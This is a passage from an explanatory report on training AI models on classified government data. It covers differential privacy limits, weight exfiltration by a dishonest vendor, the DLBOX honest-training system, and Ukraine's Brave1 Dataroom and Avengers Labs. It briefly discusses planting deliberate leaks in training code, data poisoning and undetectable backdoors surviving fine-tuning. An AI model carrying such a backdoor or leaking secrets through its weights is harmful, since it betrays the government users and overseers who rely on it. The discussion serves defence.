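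Suppose a model trained without a certain report would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the agent's name. With $\varepsilon = 3$, adding the report can multiply that chance by at most about 20, to 1 in 50,000. But if the name appears in five reports, the limit applies once for each report, and the maximum factor becomes $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. The guarantee would then allow the model to reveal the name every time.

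This is a serious drawback for intelligence work, where important people and places turn up in many reports. Engineers could treat all the reports about one agent as a single example, but the model would then learn less about the subjects analysts ask about. The noise also tends to make a model less accurate. *DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes differential privacy as limited in its usability and its ability to scale to large jobs.

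Retrieval therefore looks like the best general choice for secrets that only some users may see. The department could still fine-tune a shared model on material that all its users are cleared to read, such as doctrine, acronyms and report formats. Separate versions of the model would suit a few large compartments with stable groups of users.

### If the company writes the training code

So far the leaks have been accidental, but a dishonest company could cause one on purpose. If it writes the training code and receives the finished model, it can use the weights to carry data out of the building. Isolating the site from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the model is supposed to leave the site. A model with 70 billion weights might fill a 140-gigabyte file, and 1% of that file could hold more than 400,000 pages of plain text.

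Hur and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out such leaks completely, because a useful model must contain some information about its training data. Their system, DLBOX, is designed to allow only honest training. It checks that the code prepares every example in the same way, measures errors by the same rule, and changes the weights only through the combined results. In tests on image models and small language models, it blocked three known kinds of deliberate leak and lengthened training by 4% on average. It doesn't stop a model from memorising a name during ordinary training.

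DLBOX runs on processors that hide a program's contents from whoever operates the computer, so it also protects the company's code and model from the site's owner. That could persuade a company to bring its best model to a government site. But if the government can't see the weights, it can't examine them for tampering, and being able to do so was one of the main reasons it wanted its own environment.

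The simplest protection is to keep the trained weights at the site and give the company only test scores. This works for a language model that analysts use over a secure network, but not for a drone model, whose weights have to leave the site.

### Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine already lets outside developers train models on its battlefield data. In January 2026 Brave1, the country's defence technology cluster, launched the Dataroom with the defence and digital ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American company Palantir. It runs on Palantir's software. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes collections of ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses. Developers who pass a security check can use the images to train and test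 models for interceptor drones.

More than 100 Ukrainian companies have gained access to the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry says they train "their own AI models", which suggests that they keep the results, but its announcements don't specify who owns the weights or what companies may take out of the environment. The weights presumably leave in some form, since an interceptor drone has to carry its model on board.

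The rules are clearer for Avengers Labs, a separate platform built by the ministry team behind Delta, Ukraine's battle management system. It holds 5 million labelled frames showing targets such as tanks, artillery and infantry. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary, describes a March 2026 government resolution that bars direct access that would let companies extract, copy or transfer the footage. Companies train through the platform instead, under agreements that cover confidentiality and how the ministry will monitor compliance. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for these rights. The summary doesn't cover who owns the trained models. A separate government policy, approved in April, emphasises that contracts should settle who owns the results of defence development.

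Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also trained its own detector on this footage. The detector finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which gives no figure for false detections. In August 2026 Britain signed an agreement for access to the platform, which the UK government announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

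Ukraine has good reason to restrict the footage. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer who makes AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard says that training video could reveal areas of operation, tactics and targeting. A finished detector reveals much less because it only draws boxes around objects and labels them, although an enemy who captured one could still test which vehicles it recognises. The compromise therefore suits narrow models better than language models, which can repeat their training text.

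Palantir's role raises a different concern, because a government that runs its site on a foreign company's software has to trust that company. Lunden (2026) reports in *Palantir and Ukraine’s Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”* that a Swiss army audit warned that data in Palantir's systems could reach the US government. Palantir said there was "no basis" for the claim and that its customers have full control of their data.

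### Which benefits of ownership survive

When a company trains its model at a government site, the government still controls the data it adds and who can enter the site. It can check that data for poisoning and hold back a test set, but it can't repeat the training to look for tampering unless the company shares its code.

The government still receives a base model that the company has already trained, as it would under Bang's plan. It knows no more than any other customer about how the company made the model, and an undetectable backdoor could survive the extra training.

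The government would also have to repeat the extra training, the tests for leaks and the security approval whenever it changed base models. The next vendor's model can search a library of secret reports without retraining. Training on secret data makes sense mainly when a model needs a skill it can't get by looking up documents, such as recognising a new submarine in sonar recordings that no company has access to.
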